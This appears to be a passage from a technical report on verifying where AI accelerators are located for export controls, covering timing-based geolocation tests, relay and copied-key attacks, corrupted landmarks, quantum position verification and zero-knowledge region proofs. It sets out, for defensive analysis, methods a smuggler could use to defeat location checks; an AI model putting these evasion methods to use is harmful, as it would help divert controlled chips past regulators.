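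| Machine | Landmarks that got a reply | Radius of the tightest disc | Distance from the claimed site | False sites ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Not given | 9 of 11 |
| V100 (2017 design) | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 169, one of them discarded | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The tightest disc varied by a factor of 40, largely because the distance to the nearest landmark varied. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* likewise predicts that precision will typically be only country-level, but potentially very high if a landmark is very close.

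The Sofia test ruled out all 11 false sites, but they were far away. They included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, and even the nearest, Reykjavik, is about 3,700 km from Sofia. A test for export controls would be harder because it would put the false sites just across a border. The comparison also assumed that the B200 was in the advertised data center, which nobody independently confirmed, so the 44 km figure shows only that the timing agreed with the provider's claim.

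As far as anyone knows, the providers in these tests were cooperative. Alpay and Alpay argue that a dishonest provider could only add delay, but they didn't test this. The timed replies were also ordinary network responses from the host machine, and the GPU didn't sign them.

### Tests with dishonest targets

*Dude, where's that IP?*, by Phillipa Gill and colleagues (2010), was the first well-known study of cheating. It found that a target could make delay-based methods return a false position by delaying its replies. The cheat had to trade the accuracy of the forgery against the risk of detection. Methods that also used information about network routes did worse, because they gave the cheat more to manipulate.

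Abdou and colleagues then designed a check that doesn't try to find the computer. Client Presence Verification (CPV) asks only whether it is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks. Call the landmarks X, Y and Z and the computer P. If P is inside the triangle, the three smaller triangles that it forms with each pair of landmarks exactly fill the large one:

area(XYP) + area(YZP) + area(ZXP) = area(XYZ)

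CPV tests whether a machine, P, is inside the triangle formed by three other machines. P forms a smaller triangle with each pair of them, and the areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the large one if P is inside it, or to more if P is outside. CPV measures the delays between all four machines, treats them as lengths, and calculates the areas. It repeats this many times and accepts the claim that P is inside if the combined area matches the large triangle's area closely enough in a large enough share of the rounds.

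An April 2013 test of CPV used 80 research servers in the United States and Canada and 34 triangles that ranged from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. Each server's claimed location was the center of each triangle. The claim was roughly true in 146 cases, where the server was somewhere inside the triangle, and false in 2,301.

| Rounds of measurement | Honest rejected, all cases | Liars accepted, all cases | Honest rejected, away from the edges | Liars accepted, away from the edges |
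|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 21% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 600 | 13% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The last two columns leave out honest servers closer to a side of the triangle than a tenth of that side's length. The check then also accepts fewer lying servers, because it no longer has to be lenient enough to admit borderline cases. For an export check, this is a reason to choose regions whose edges are far from any legitimate data center.

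CPV also rejected false claims more reliably when they were farther from the true location. Of the 1,803 false claims that were more than 200 km away, it rejected 1,749 (97%) and missed 54.

These error rates are probably lower than they would be on new servers. Abdou and colleagues chose the tolerance and pass mark for each triangle knowing which servers were inside it, then counted the errors on the same servers. They don't report a separate test on servers that weren't used for tuning.

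The experiment also didn't test interference with the timing, because the liars only claimed false positions. The paper addresses interference with a proof that adding delay can't make a computer outside the triangle appear to be inside. Added delay can make one of the calculated one-way delays smaller than the real one, but it can't reduce the measured totals from which CPV calculates them. The proof treats delay as a stand-in for distance, so it may not cover a cheat whose private connection is much faster than the ones between the landmarks.

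*Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*, a 2017 study by the same three researchers, had much less reassuring results. It tested methods that estimate a target's position, and this time the target could tamper with the timing. Targets misrepresented their locations by more than 15,000 km, in some cases placing the false position within 100 km of where they wanted it.

*How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), by Zachary Weinberg and colleagues, timed 2,269 servers from seven proxy services, which let customers appear to be in another country and had a commercial reason to lie about where their servers were. About a third of the servers were definitely not in the country their operator advertised, and another third might not have been. This is good evidence that timing can expose false claims outside a laboratory. But the companies were lying to customers who rarely check,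 so they probably had little reason to prepare for a timing test, whereas a chip smuggler would know to expect one.

Kohls and Diaz gave their simulated cheats more control than any of these studies did. The cheats ran some of the measuring servers as well as the servers with false claimed locations. With 50 dishonest servers out of 1,000 and no defense, between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded. VerLoc's defense is a score that counts how many of a server's timings are plausible for its claimed location. With the score in use, accuracy for honest servers began to fall only when the cheats controlled more than 20% of the network, and VerLoc accepted false locations only when they controlled more than 30%.

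### Why estimates move and upper bounds hold

The 2010 and 2017 studies tested attacks on best-fit estimates of a position, whereas an export check can use upper bounds on distance. Their results therefore don't show that timing is useless against a determined cheat, nor does the CPV proof establish that it is safe.

A simple example shows how differently the two behave. Suppose that a chip is in Shanghai, right beside one landmark, and that a second landmark is in Singapore, 3,800 km away. The operator delays its replies to the Shanghai landmark until the chip seems to be 3,800 km from there as well. Let x be the chip's estimated distance from Shanghai along the line to Singapore. An ordinary best-fit method picks the x that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

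(x − 3,800)² + ((3,800 − x) − 3,800)² = (x − 3,800)² + x²

The smallest sum is at x = 1,900. The estimate has moved 1,900 km, into the South China Sea, although the chip is still in Shanghai.

The upper bound from Singapore hasn't changed. Light in fiber needs at least 38 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back, and the operator in Shanghai can't shorten that by manipulating its replies. The disc around Singapore therefore still has a radius of at least 3,800 km and includes Shanghai, so the claim that the chip is outside China remains unproved.

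The delay also makes the measurements inconsistent, since the best-fit position is off by 1,900 km from the distance estimated for each of the two landmarks. A verifier that checks how well the delays agree would detect this, but one that uses upper bounds doesn't need to, because the chip fails whether or not the delay is detected.

Kohls and Diaz found the same limit when they listed what a cheat could do. A cheat that controls both servers in a pair can report any timing it likes. If the other server is honest, the cheat can delay its reply to fake a location farther from that server than its true one, but it can't speed up its reply to fake a closer one. A smuggler whose chip in Shanghai must reply quickly to a landmark in Singapore would have to fake a closer location.

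The upper bound on distance holds only if the landmark is honest, the challenge is fresh and the assumed speed is a true maximum, and it applies only to whatever sent the reply. With ordinary ping messages, a target can sometimes make its replies look quicker than they were. VerLoc prevents this by sending a random number that the reply must return.

The unsigned memo claims that proxies and artificial delay "cannot defeat the verification system". For artificial delay, this is true if the verifier approves chips using only upper bounds on their distance from honest landmarks, but not if it estimates a best-fit location and checks which country that falls in.

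### CSET's figure of 20 miles

Timing is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. The figure comes from a Tech Times article cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which adds that timing therefore can't reliably distinguish nearby data centers.

The figure of 20 miles (32 km) is plausible. Light in fiber travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so an upper bound that tight needs a landmark in the same metropolitan area, a direct connection and a very quick reply. The B200 test came fairly close, with a disc of 79 km and an estimate within 44 km of the claimed site. In 2024, IAPS gave a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, depending on the method and other conditions. The 20 miles is a best case, so it isn't a sound assumption for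 every chip when planning a landmark network.

Accuracy of 32 km would be far more than the Malaysian firm needs to show that its chips are outside China. It would also reveal a lot about their location, because a circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, around 1% of Malaysia's area. An operator that wants to disclose only the country has reason to object to a verifier that keeps the most accurate result it can get.

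CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timing with physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Feldgoise told Tavenner. This is a strong result about cost, within the model's assumptions, but it doesn't replace measurements of how often timing would catch a smuggler who tries to defeat it. Feldgoise himself says timing has serious limitations.

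### What carries over to AI chips

Data centers usually have better connections than homes or offices, so their replies should be quicker and the discs smaller. The improvement over the published tests may be modest, though, because most of the computers in those tests were already servers.

Better connections help dishonest operators too. The liars in the CPV test used whatever connections their research servers had. The Malaysian firm's five thousand chips are probably worth more than $100 million, and an operator with that much at stake could pay for a private line, so the 2013 false-acceptance rates are weak evidence of how the test would perform against a rich opponent.

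The chip's secret key is an advantage over the older tests, most of which identified a computer by its internet address, so any machine that received traffic for that address could answer. But Alpay and Alpay's discs would have been larger if the landmarks had waited for a signature, and apparently no one has published how much larger.

Geography may affect accuracy more than any other factor discussed here. VerLoc's simulation covered Europe, CPV covered the United States and Canada, and *BFT-PoLoc* concentrated on the United States. Southeast Asia, where the licensing rules have just tightened, has undersea cables and fewer alternative routes between some countries, so honest firms there might fail location checks more often. A few weeks of measurements from landmarks in Singapore, Johor Bahru and Jakarta to data centers with public addresses would largely show whether they do, without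 anyone revealing a secret site.

### No public adversarial trial on AI chips

As of 5 December 2026, no public trial appears to have tested whether an AI chip could be made to pass a timing check from the wrong place. The evidence that such an attempt would fail comes from physics, proofs, and experiments on other computers.

The demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips had no reported opponent, so it doesn't show how accurate timing is against an adversary. According to Transformer, it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software on Google's machines. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks cheaply instead of building them. But Cloud Run customers choose a region, not a building, so the verifier would have to rely on Google for each landmark's location and allow for any uncertainty in it. Tee and Happel's 2026 experiments tested whether a verifier could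 recognize a particular GPU, not whether it could locate one.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were feasible and called them "new" and "untested" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Researchers have been testing delay-based location for two decades, but "untested" is fair for a signed check on AI chips whose owner is trying to cheat. The association's members make the chips and would be well placed to run such a test.

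IAPS wrote in September 2026 that delay-based verification would reportedly debut on Blackwell chips. Data from many customers' chips would show how often honest operators fail and how much the results vary from day to day, but not how many dishonest operators pass, because nobody would know which operators were dishonest.

A useful trial would put chips at known sites on both sides of a border and hire a team to cheat. The team would have a realistic budget and control everything a real operator controls, including the server, the network equipment and the building's connections. The organizers would publish, for each distance from the border, how often chips on the wrong side passed and how often chips on the right side failed.

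Even if every attempt to cheat failed, a regulator would learn more from the variety of tricks the team tried than from the number of attempts. When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes roughly 300 failed attempts to show that fewer than 1% would succeed. But attempts at cheating aren't independent. A smuggler who finds one trick that works can use it on every check, and would then succeed close to 100% of the time.

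## Relays, stand-ins and copied keys

Nearly forty years of research could help someone cheat a location check. A chip smuggler has much the same task as a thief who steals cars with wireless keys, because both must convince a verifier that a distant key is nearby. Cryptographers developed distance bounding to stop these attacks, which they classify by who takes part.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. The quick-reply exchange described earlier, in which the chip signs only after the clock has stopped, follows their design. Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published a lighter version in 2005, which *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) counts among the canonical designs. In their protocol, the device and the verifier use a shared secret key to derive two lists of bits before the timing starts. The verifier then names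 a list, and the device immediately returns the next bit from it.

A cheat without the key can question the device beforehand, guessing which list the verifier will name. Half the time it guesses correctly and has the right bit. Otherwise it has to guess the bit, so its chance of passing one round is:

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

Its chance of passing 64 rounds in a row is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

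Brands and Chaum's design suits AI chips better because a landmark needs only the chip's public key. With a shared secret, each landmark would have to hold that secret or something derived from it, and anyone who hacked the landmark could then impersonate the chip.

### Four ways to seem closer

The best-known cheat is mafia fraud, which *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) traces to a 1987 paper by Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier. In the usual example, a diner pays by card at a crooked restaurant, whose terminal relays the card's replies to an accomplice buying jewelry across town. The diner suspects nothing, and the card and the jeweler's terminal both work correctly.

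| Fraud | Who takes part | What they do | Equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A dishonest device, alone | It makes itself seem close, for example by replying early | A chip in Shanghai sends its reply before the challenge arrives |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider, between an honest device and an honest verifier | The outsider passes messages between them | The operator passes challenges to a chip in Shanghai and returns its replies |
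| Terrorist fraud | A dishonest distant device and an accomplice near the verifier | The device helps the accomplice pass but keeps its long-term key | A chip in Shanghai gives a machine in Johor what it needs to answer one check |
| Distance hijacking | A dishonest distant device and an honest one near the verifier | The distant device takes credit for the honest one's quick replies | Chip 4417 in Shanghai signs for replies that chip 4418 made in Johor |

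A fresh random challenge stops distance fraud because the chip can't compute the right reply until the challenge reaches it. The other frauds depend on who holds the key.

Most of this research treats a device and its owner as one party, but an AI chip and its operator are separate. The operator is the suspect, but it doesn't have the chip's key, and the chip signs only what the maker's firmware allows. A dishonest operator can therefore get from its own chip only a signed reply to a particular challenge, which an outsider with a cable could also get.

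Terrorist fraud then reduces to plain relaying. According to *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009), the accomplice in that fraud never receives the long-term key but needs some help from the device. Sound firmware wouldn't provide that help. The fraud becomes possible again if a secret leaves the hardware, even if it is only the short-lived number r used in the quick-reply exchange.

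*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) lists distance hijacking as a more recent attack. The attack fails if the chip signs its reply during the timed exchange, because a reply signed with chip 4418's key can't pass for one from chip 4417. If the chip signs afterward, its firmware must sign only for exchanges that the chip itself carried out.

### How far a relay can reach

A relay in Johor can give a chip in Shanghai a Malaysian internet address, but it can't make the chip appear closer to the landmark than it is. The signal has to travel from the landmark to the relay, on to the chip, and back the same way. That route is never shorter than the direct one, so the distance bound holds with or without a relay.

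What a relay can use is the slack, the part of the permitted time that an honest nearby chip doesn't need. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, express it as a distance. Let T be the longest round-trip time the verifier accepts, T_min the fastest time for an honest chip, and v the signal speed. The farthest that a chip can be from the relay and still pass is:

d_hide = v × (T − T_min) / 2

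Suppose an honest chip at the relay's position needs 2 ms and the limit is 10 ms. The remaining 8 ms would let a chip up to 800 km beyond the relay pass if the signal traveled through fiber, or up to 1,200 km if it traveled through air.

The relay's location determines whether 800 km matters. The nearest part of China is about 1,950 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms limit there is safe. In Hanoi, the same limit would admit a chip in Nanning, China, about 320 km away. A 1.4 ms limit would exclude all of China at fiber speed, but the honest chip that needs 2 ms would also fail. The verifier in Hanoi has to move its landmark closer to the chip, find other evidence or accept some risk.

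The same arithmetic shows when an ordinary proxy can fool a verifier. A signal needs at least 38 ms to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back by fiber. A verifier in Singapore that accepted replies within 50 ms could pass a chip in Shanghai behind a good proxy, but a verifier with a 19.5 ms limit would reject it.

A faster line uses less of the slack, and cost is unlikely to prevent an operator from renting one. IAPS estimated that a private fiber between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would rent for $7,800 to $117,000 a month. That is a small expense for an operator with five thousand chips.

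### Limits based on honest chips

A verifier can base its time limit on the distance to the excluded region, as in these examples, or on how long honest firms' chips usually take to reply. The second method rejects fewer honest firms, but any variation in those reply times gives a relay extra time.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied this problem for chips with a 5G radio built into the same package. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each data center. The chip would reply through that cell, bypassing the operator's server, which could otherwise delay or alter the messages. The time limit would be set so that 99.9% of honest replies meet it.

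In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 5G timing was far too irregular. The gap between the limit and the fastest honest reply was 39.28 ms, equivalent to about 3,900 km of fiber. A 750 km relay, whose fiber alone adds 7.5 ms, changed the median reply time by less than 1 ms. The cell sends messages only in scheduled slots, so much of the relay's delay probably overlapped with time the message would have spent waiting anyway.

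A faster type of 5G connection cut the gap to 2.60 ms, equivalent to 260 km of fiber, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. That would be enough in Singapore or Tokyo, but not in Hanoi. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a single chip on an otherwise idle cell, and they describe the slack formula as an estimate, not a security guarantee.

About one honest reply in a thousand would still miss the limit, so a single failure shouldn't disable a chip. In their design, each successful reply lets the chip keep computing for a short time, and the verifier flags a chip that misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If honest misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million for each set of 1,000 checks.

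The scheme has two drawbacks for the Malaysian firm. The firm's present chips have no such radio, and the verifier would know the position of the private cell, which is inside the firm's site. A carrier could in principle run the check and tell the verifier only the country, but the verifier would then have to trust the carrier.

### Machines that answer for the chip

If the timed reply isn't signed, the operator doesn't need a relay, because any machine in Johor can answer the landmark while the accelerator runs in Shanghai. Alpay and Alpay's measurements of rented GPUs had this weakness because the host machine sent the timed replies.

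Alpay and Alpay argue that fingerprinting the GPU closes the gap. Their program measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. The resulting map hardly changed over six hours at full load, and it distinguished two Blackwell chips perfectly. But the two chips were different products, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

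A larger problem is that the map and the network timing are separate measurements. A machine in Johor could still supply the quick reply while the genuine chip supplied the map from Shanghai. Putting both results into one certificate proves that nobody changed them afterward, but not that they came from the same place. The map also stays the same between checks, so an operator might be able to save it and resend it.

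*Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses a similar trick, in which a cheat combines valid attestations from different servers. Its design ties a protected program's attestation to evidence from a separate security chip in the same chassis that the chassis belongs to a known cloud provider. This could help the Malaysian firm if it rented space on a large provider's machines, but much less if it owned the building and the servers, since the evidence would then come from the party under suspicion.

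### When someone copies the key

A signature made inside the timed period stops a stand-in that doesn't have the key. But if the operator copies chip 4417's key into a small computer beside the landmark, that computer can answer in a fraction of a millisecond while the real chip is anywhere on Earth. The distance bound is still correct, but it now applies to the computer. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) calls this attack impersonation fraud and lists it alongside the distance, mafia and terrorist frauds.

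A tighter limit or a closer landmark doesn't help against a copied key, because the copy would reply faster than an honest chip, whose replies have to pass through a firewall and a busy network.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted attestation keys from current secure-computing hardware by physical attack. For a regulator, the cost per chip matters most, because every chip should have its own key and copying one key lets a cheat move only one chip undetected. The Malaysian firm would have to repeat the attack five thousand times to move all its chips, which might not be worthwhile if the process sometimes destroyed a chip. A leak of the manufacturer's key for certifying chips would be much worse, because a cheat could then create valid identities without opening any chip.

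### Protecting the key

The most direct defence is hardware that resists opening and erases its key if someone tries. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects its attestation keys, is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Existing chips were built for cloud customers, who usually worry about software on a shared machine, and not to stop a smuggler who owns the machine and can take it to a laboratory.

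*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that better physical protection of the identity key would make location checks much more trustworthy than checks on existing hardware. The protection needed depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues call for resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and list it as an open challenge. IAPS suggests that enforcing export rules against large international companies requires exceptionally secure hardware or software, and that guarding against opponents who don't mind getting caught requires provable security. No chip now on sale appears to be provably secure.

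*Attestable Audit* recommends keeping sensitive hardware with a host that has no reason to cheat, such as a suitable cloud provider. A regulator could require this for landmarks. It works less well for the accelerators, because the regulator would need to know that they had stayed with that host, which is much the same as knowing their location.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint based on slight differences in speed between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use such differences to distinguish nominally identical graphics processors. This is also a privacy risk for operators, because a customer who can run programs on a chip may be able to recognize it later.

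In Tee and Happel's test, a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it is the chip's fingerprint. A starting number, called the seed, changes that order. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many seeds before selling it. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each seed only once so that an operator couldn't resend an old answer.

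The experiment used 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each. Eight runs served as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

That is promising for a workshop paper, but 24 chips is a very small sample. The Malaysian firm has five thousand, and the chance that two look alike rises with the number of chips. Tee and Happel also haven't tested whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. Recording the fingerprints seems manageable. Each run takes 2.9 seconds and each seed needs eight runs, so recording enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 100 minutes per chip.

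The greater difficulty is that each run takes so long that making it even 1% faster would hide the time a signal needs to travel thousands of kilometers. Without a tight time limit, the fingerprint shows that the genuine chip still exists and can be reached, but not where it is.

Tee and Happel also require that nobody can simulate the chip fast enough to answer in its place. They suggest developing many fingerprint tests and keeping some in reserve, so that a cheat who defeated the known tests could still fail a new one. This would deter some people, but it gives much weaker assurance than the mathematics behind a signature.

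### Work that only a real accelerator can do

A copied key is dangerous partly because signing takes so little computation that one cheap computer could hold thousands of copied keys and answer for all of them. A verifier could remove that advantage by demanding a calculation that takes an accelerator a few milliseconds and an ordinary processor far longer, so that the stand-in would also have to be an accelerator.

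The landmarks would have to challenge all the firm's chips at the same time. Otherwise, one genuine accelerator in Johor could answer for the others in turn. If all five thousand had to work at once, a smuggler would need about as much computing power in Malaysia as it claimed to have there, so moving the original chips would bring little profit.

However, the calculation would interrupt customers' work, and a chip faster than the registered model would finish with time to spare. A correct answer would also show only that enough computing power was near the landmark, not that chip 4417 was.

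### Why timing cannot replace a secret

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that if the device at the claimed position has no secret that its opponents lack, a group of cheats working together can defeat any position check that uses non-quantum messages. A better arrangement of landmarks and challenges in such a check therefore can't make up for a copied key.

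In the simplest case, two landmarks sit at opposite ends of a line, and the claimed position is halfway between them, at distance D from each. Both landmarks send their challenges at time 0. An honest device receives both at time D/c, where c is the speed of light, and combines them. Its answer reaches each landmark at time 2D/c.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but a cheat stands at a distance e on either side of it. Each receives the nearer landmark's challenge at time (D − e)/c, keeps a copy and sends another to its partner. The copies cross a distance of 2e, so both cheats have both challenges at time (D + e)/c. Each then works out the answer and sends it to the nearer landmark, where it arrives at:

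(D + e)/c + (D − e)/c = 2D/c

The false answer arrives exactly when the honest one would have, so timing can't expose the cheating. Adding landmarks doesn't help, because the colluders can add partners. The theorem does assume many partners, since it lets the colluders control all the space that honest parties don't occupy, as ERCIM News' *position based quantum cryptography* explains.

The theorem doesn't apply to an AI chip as long as its key is secret, because the cheats can exchange challenges but can't sign them. *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using single photons* (2025) notes this exception, stating that the task can't be done securely by classical means "without physical exchange of a private key". Nvidia makes that physical exchange when it ships a chip with a key inside. Once someone copies the key, the exception no longer applies.

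Despite the theorem, a quick signed reply still shows that someone who could use the key was inside the disc, since the cheats have to be near enough to receive the challenges and answer in time. This does little for export controls, because a smuggler can email a copied key to Johor.

Chandran and colleagues got around their own result by assuming that the cheats can keep only a limited part of a very large challenge. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) notes that the proofs also needed a strong restriction on what the cheats could compute. The approach looks weak against a chip smuggler, who could rent a line fast enough to forward everything a landmark sends.

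### Quantum position verification

The cheats in that proof succeed because each can keep a copy of a challenge and pass another copy on. Quantum position verification relies on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarization of a single photon (the direction in which its light wave vibrates). One verifier sends a photon, and each verifier sends part of the instruction for measuring it. A cheat who intercepts the photon early doesn't yet know how to measure it, and can't keep it while also sending it to a partner.

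This is not absolutely secure either. Cheats can still succeed if they share enough entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked more closely than classical physics allows. The aim is to make the attack require far more of these particles than anyone can produce.

In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) placed the device being checked between two verifiers about 2 km apart. The device's slowest reply arrived 248 nanoseconds after the earliest time the speed of light allows. Light travels about 74 meters in that time, so the device's position was uncertain by that distance. All five trials succeeded, each with ten million rounds sent at two million a second. Fan-Yuan and colleagues calculate that cheaters would need at least ten million perfectly entangled pairs every second, more than a hundred times what current equipment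 can deliver.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test over a shorter distance, with verifiers 195 meters apart in a US government laboratory, but with fewer assumptions. The method doesn't require trust in the quantum equipment, because the statistics of the results show whether it worked. Of 335 runs, each lasting two or four minutes, 326 passed. The method narrowed the device's location to a volume 4.5 times smaller than an ordinary timing protocol could with the same delays.

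Kavuri and colleagues claim security for their experiment only against cheaters who share almost no entanglement beforehand. They acknowledge that two pairs of particles, each as weakly entangled as those from their own source, could break the version they built, and show that longer challenges would make the attack harder. They also say much work remains before anyone can deploy such systems widely.

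Quantum verification won't fix export checks soon. Accelerators can't measure single photons, so the firm would need a separate instrument, and the verifier would still have to link it to the chips. Photons also get lost over long distances. Even the very clear fiber in Fan-Yuan and colleagues' experiment would lose half of them in about 21 km. A position accurate to 75 meters would also identify the firm's building, but the firm wants to disclose only the country.

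Proving that a quantum measurement happened somewhere also doesn't prove that a particular machine is there. *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (Bartusek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing definitions guarantee only that part of a group of cheats is at the claimed place. It proposes a stronger test, which shows that the ability to compute a secret function exists at that place and nowhere else. This is almost exactly what a chip verifier needs, because it would rule out a second copy of the key. But the test is still theoretical, because its proof relies on an idealized way of hiding how a program works.

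### Corrupted landmarks

An operator that can't copy a key might try to hack the landmarks that time the chip's responses. The damage depends on how the verifier combines the landmarks' reports. If it estimates a best-fit position, an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the result by about 700 km, according to a 2021 study that IAPS cites. If it uses each report as an upper bound on distance, one hacked landmark can be enough to falsify the result, as noted earlier.

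Adding landmarks can therefore make this problem worse. Suppose each of 50 landmarks has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others, and any of them can clear any chip. The chance that the attacker controls at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If only three landmarks can clear Malaysian chips and two must agree, the chance that an attacker controls enough of them falls to about 0.03%. The real figure would be higher if all three ran the same software, since one flaw could expose them all. Different owners and software would help keep their failures independent.

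This arrangement needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be, so that a hacked landmark in Brazil can't clear a chip registered in Malaysia. IAPS recommends a central registry of chips at specific locations, and dense landmarks where the risk of diversion is high. For this purpose the registry could list only each chip's country, which would disclose much less about the firm's site.

The verifier can test its landmarks by having them time chips it has placed at known sites. This would expose a faulty clock or a landmark that someone had moved. It might not expose a landmark that gave false times only for chip 4417, so the verifier still needs a second landmark under separate control.

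An attacker could also imitate a landmark instead of hacking it. In Rajaraman and colleagues' 5G scheme, an attacker might set up a radio in China that broadcasts the identity of an approved cell. They would defend against this by comparing the cell named in the chip's signed reply with the carrier's record of where the chip is connected. The carrier would have no such record for the false cell, so the attacker would have to pass the traffic through a real cell in the approved region, and the time limit would apply again. They have specified this defence but not simulated it.

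Imitation is most dangerous in the more private design, in which the chip times the landmark and reports only that it is in an allowed area. If an attacker copied the key of a landmark in Singapore and used it to run a fake landmark in Shanghai, every chip nearby would get quick, correctly signed answers and calculate that it was in Singapore. This could hide thousands of chips, whereas copying a chip's key hides only one.

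## Proving membership of a region in zero knowledge

Landmark timings can show that the Malaysian firm's chips are outside China, but the exact timings also reveal roughly where in Malaysia the chips are. With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm could keep the timings private and prove to BIS only that the chips are outside China. The method is easiest to follow for a sealed position, and it needs only small changes to work with sealed timings.

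Let P be the public region, (x, y) the position, r a random number and C the commitment made from them. The operator proves this statement:

"I know x, y and r that produce C, a trusted party has signed C, and (x, y) lies in P."

BIS sees C, the signature and the map of P. The operator keeps x, y and r.

The operator's software first turns the statement into a list of equations, called a circuit, that uses only addition and multiplication. The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. The software then produces a short proof that the operator knows values satisfying every equation. More equations generally mean a slower proof. Checking a border consists almost entirely of comparisons, which are awkward in this arithmetic because numbers that wrap around have no natural order.

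### A rectangle

Suppose P runs from x = 2 to x = 12 and from y = 1 to y = 10, and the secret position is (9, 5). The position is inside P if none of these four differences is negative:

- x − 2 = 7
- 12 − x = 3
- y − 1 = 4
- 10 − y = 5

To prove that a difference isn't negative, the operator writes it in binary with a fixed number of digits. Four are enough here, so 7 becomes 0111. The circuit requires each digit b to satisfy b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and requires the digits, multiplied by their place values (8, 4, 2 and 1), to add up to the difference.

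A position outside the rectangle can't pass. For example, at x = 14, the second difference is −2. If the numbers wrap around at the prime 10,007, −2 becomes 10,005, which takes 14 binary digits, and the circuit allows only four.

Programmers have left this check out by mistake. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a prototype that unlocked digital content for people near a chosen spot. The software worked out whether the user was close enough, but no equation forced the user to enter the true answer. With the radius set at 50 meters, the prototype accepted every position tested, out to 52 meters, and a dishonest user could have passed from any distance. The corrected circuit rejected everything beyond 50 meters. Its median proving time rose from 41 to 76 milliseconds, which is a small delay.

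### A convex polygon

A convex polygon has no dents, so a point is inside it if the point is on the inner side of every edge. For an edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), going counterclockwise around the polygon, the circuit computes:

s = (x₂ − x₁)(y − y₁) − (y₂ − y₁)(x − x₁)

The value s is positive on the inner side, zero on the edge and negative on the outer side. The table shows the values of s for a triangle and two positions.

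| Edge | s at (5, 4) | s at (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) to (12, 1) | 30 | 40 |
| (12, 1) to (2, 11) | 40 | −10 |
| (2, 11) to (2, 1) | 30 | 70 |

The position (5, 4) is inside the triangle. The position (9, 5) was inside the rectangle but is outside the triangle, because it is on the wrong side of the sloping edge. The operator proves the signs with binary digits, as before. The circuit must also confirm that the position lies in some rectangle around the polygon. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could choose coordinates so large that their products wrap around to small positive numbers.

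To prove that a position is outside a convex polygon, the operator only needs to show that s is negative for one edge. The proof should hide which edge that is, because identifying it would reveal which side of the excluded region the chip is on.

### A country as a list of map cells

Malaysia has two separate parts and a ragged coastline, so neither shape fits it. The parties can instead divide the map into small squares and list the ones that lie in Malaysia. The operator then proves that its position falls in a listed square without revealing which one.

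To limit the computation, BIS hashes the list in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one number, the root, remains. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly forge. The operator proves that a chain of hashes leads from its square to the root. Malaysia has about 330,000 squares of one square kilometer, so the chain has 19 hashes. If the squares were 100 meters wide, there would be about 33 million of them, but the chain would have only 25 hashes.

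If BIS lists only squares wholly inside Malaysia and omits those that straddle the border, no position outside Malaysia can pass, but an honest firm just inside the border will fail. For a claim that the accelerator is outside an excluded country, the list should contain only squares wholly outside that country.

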